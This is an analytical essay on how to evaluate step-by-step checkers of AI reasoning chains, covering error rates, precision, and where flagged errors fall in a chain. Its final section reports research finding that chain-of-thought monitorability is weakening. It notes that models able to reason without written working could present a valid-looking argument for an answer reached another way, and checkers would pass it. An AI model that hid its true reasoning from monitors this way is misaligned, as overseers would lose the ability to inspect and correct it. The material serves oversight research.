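Planted errors are a poor guide to the miss rate on natural ones. In grade-school problems, the premise-finding method PARC did about 20 points better on planted errors than on natural ones. *SAFE* (2026), which describes a checker for questions that combine several facts, also found that planted errors alone were not enough to train the checker. Adding hard cases of the kind that arise in real use raised performance by 2.9 points on average, and by 4.2 on MuSiQue, the hardest of its benchmarks.

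The result also depends on how much the critic knows about what to look for. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted several kinds of error in reasoning chains, and omissions were the hardest for every model to detect. It compared three prompts:

| Prompt | Omissions caught | Clean chains flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% |
| With a list of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% |

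The second prompt catches far more omissions without raising more false alarms, but the list presumably matched the kinds of error the researchers had planted. Nobody can give a critic such an exact list for natural errors, so the improvement may be smaller in practice. The third prompt catches more omissions but also raises more false alarms. If 5% of chains had an omission and the rest were clean, about 17% of the second prompt's flags would be justified, compared with about 9% of the third's.

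When the same critic judged the same chains five times, its verdicts on omissions also varied. A builder should therefore run the test more than once and report the spread. Results on planted and natural errors belong in separate tables, because a pooled rate depends mainly on how many errors someone chose to plant.

### From steps to whole chains

*Right Is Not Enough* defines a solution as correct only if every step is correct, and writes this as the product of the step verdicts, each 1 or 0. A single false alarm therefore makes the product 0 and rejects a sound chain. If false alarms are independent, an ensemble that flags 2% of correct steps will reject 18% of sound ten-step chains (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>) and 64% of sound fifty-step chains. To reject only 5% of sound ten-step chains, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

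In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which reduces the number of sound chains rejected. At a rate of 2% per step, sound ten-step chains contain 0.2 false alarms on average. If these fell in as few chains as possible, the ensemble would reject only 2% of sound chains. If no chain had more than one, it would reject 20%. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case, so it is a sensible basis for planning, but the true figure has to come from counting rejected chains.

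An ensemble is less likely to miss every error in a longer chain, because a chain with several wrong steps offers several chances to catch one. If an ensemble missed 21% of wrong steps independently, it would miss all four errors in a chain with four wrong steps about 0.2% of the time. But misses also cluster. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 missed roughly 21% of wrong steps and flagged nothing in 6% of the flawed solutions.

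### When errors are rare

As with GPT-5's flags, precision falls as errors become rarer. If *c* is the share of flawed chains that a checker rejects, *f* the share of sound chains it rejects, and *p* the share of chains that are flawed, then

precision = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

VeryTrace rejected 90.3% of the flawed grade-school solutions in ProcessBench and 11.4% of the sound ones. Zhong and colleagues report a precision of 89.5% for these rejections, which, given those two rates, implies that about 52% of the solutions were flawed. The next table keeps the two rates fixed and varies only the share of flawed chains.

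| Flawed chains | Rejected chains that are flawed (precision) | Accepted chains that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.1% |

The checker is the same in every row. Where 5% of chains are flawed, a user who investigates its rejections will find that about seven in ten were sound. The checker is more useful to someone who only wants to know which chains to trust, because acceptance lowers the chance of a flaw from 5% to 0.6%.

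Catching more errors would hardly improve precision when only 5% of chains are flawed. Even if VeryTrace rejected every flawed chain, its precision would rise only from 29% to 32%. To reach 90% without catching more errors, it would have to reject about 0.5% of sound chains instead of 11.4%. When errors are rare, a builder who wants trustworthy flags should reduce false alarms first.

The calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same as errors become rarer, but they may not. Flawed chains become rarer largely because solvers improve, and better solvers make mistakes that are harder to find. The catch rate would then fall, and the real precision would be lower than the table suggests. Scores built only from the two rates, such as the balanced F1 used in *Reasoning Jury*, have the same limitation. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of correct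 steps passed. It works for comparing critics on different test sets, but users can't work out from it how many flags will be false.

### Too early and too late

DeltaBench and ProcessBench both require a checker to find the first wrong step, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that this is difficult even for strong critics. Balcan and colleagues distinguish two ways a checker can get the position wrong.

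If step 5 is the first wrong step in an eight-step chain, a checker that flags step 7 as the first error is too late, because it has accepted step 5. Balcan and colleagues call this a soundness mistake. A checker that flags step 3 is too early, because it has rejected a correct step, and they call this a completeness mistake. The same definitions cover whole chains. If the checker finds no error, its answer counts as infinity, so accepting a flawed chain is a soundness mistake and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake.

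After a late mistake, the solver builds on a wrong step and may make things worse. After an early one, the system can often ask the solver to try again. Balcan and colleagues prove that when a checker filters a solver's steps this way, its late mistakes determine how often the system outputs a wrong chain. Treating late mistakes as worse assumes that another attempt takes little time or compute. If a person has to read every flag, or if the solver tends to replace correct lines with wrong ones, early mistakes can do more harm.

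It can be worth letting a checker be late occasionally, because this can greatly reduce its total number of mistakes. In the setting that Balcan and colleagues study, a checker starts with a list of candidate rules for which steps are acceptable, one of which is always right, and it sees the right answer after each chain. To never be late, meaning to never accept a wrong step, it has to flag every step that any remaining rule rejects. With 1,000 rules, it can make 999 early mistakes, in which it flags a correct step, because each mistake may eliminate only one rule. A checker that follows the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes no more than about ten, though some may be late. In the example that forces 999 early mistakes, a checker that is allowed one late mistake makes only one mistake in total.

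This is a worst-case result about learning and doesn't measure the error rates of any existing checker. It suggests, though, that a builder should set a small tolerance for misses rather than demand zero, because eliminating the last few misses can cause an enormous number of false alarms.

ProcessBench's score does not distinguish early verdicts from late ones, so two critics that each locate half of the errors get the same credit for flawed chains, even if one is always early on the rest and the other always late. A builder should count early and late verdicts separately and read a sample of the early ones, because some may reflect a stricter labelling policy rather than a mistake.

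### Why a gain in final accuracy is not enough

Many systems in this field report how much a checker raises the solver's accuracy. That figure is useful, but it measures the solver and the checker together. If a solver gets 60% of problems right, and 70% when told to try again, regardless of what was wrong with the first attempt, then a checker that flags half the answers at random will raise accuracy from 60% to 65% without detecting any errors. A perfect checker won't raise accuracy at all if the solver can't fix the errors it flags.

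Final accuracy also does not count wrong steps in chains that reach the right answer. The comparison of VeryTrace's code checks with model audits therefore does not show how many wrong steps the code caught, or how many of those the audits also caught. A useful control is to place the same number of flags at random and give the solver the same number of attempts, because only the gain beyond that control can come from detection.

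In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues (2025) measured how well a checker detects wrong answers, without repairing them. They had six language models answer questions from eight datasets, five times each, and took each model's most common answer. About 20,200 of these answers were right and 18,100 were wrong, and the checker had to pick out the wrong ones. The simplest signal is how many of the five answers agree. It fails when a model repeats a mistake, as GPT-4 did when it gave an actor's nationality as American four times and as Canadian, the right answer, once.

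Their method adds an NLI model that checks for contradictions between the five chains. It raised the F1 for detecting wrong answers by 5.1 points on average. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible cutoff, rose by 3.0 points, so part of the gain in F1 may come from a better-placed cutoff.

Since the solver never revises its answers in this test, the improvement must come from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The test counts a chain as correct if its answer is right, even if one of its steps is wrong, so measuring how often an ensemble misses a wrong step requires labelled steps. About 47% of the answers in the test were wrong, so the system's precision, like VeryTrace's, would fall in ordinary use, where wrong answers are less common.

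### Reasoning that is not written down

Step checkers can examine only the steps a solver writes down, and models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing any. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated. One of its tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about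 6 minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, so it will probably keep growing. An ensemble can still judge whether the written argument supports its conclusion. But a model that can solve such problems without written working can also write a valid argument for an answer it reached in some other way, and every checker could correctly pass that argument without examining the reasoning that produced the answer.
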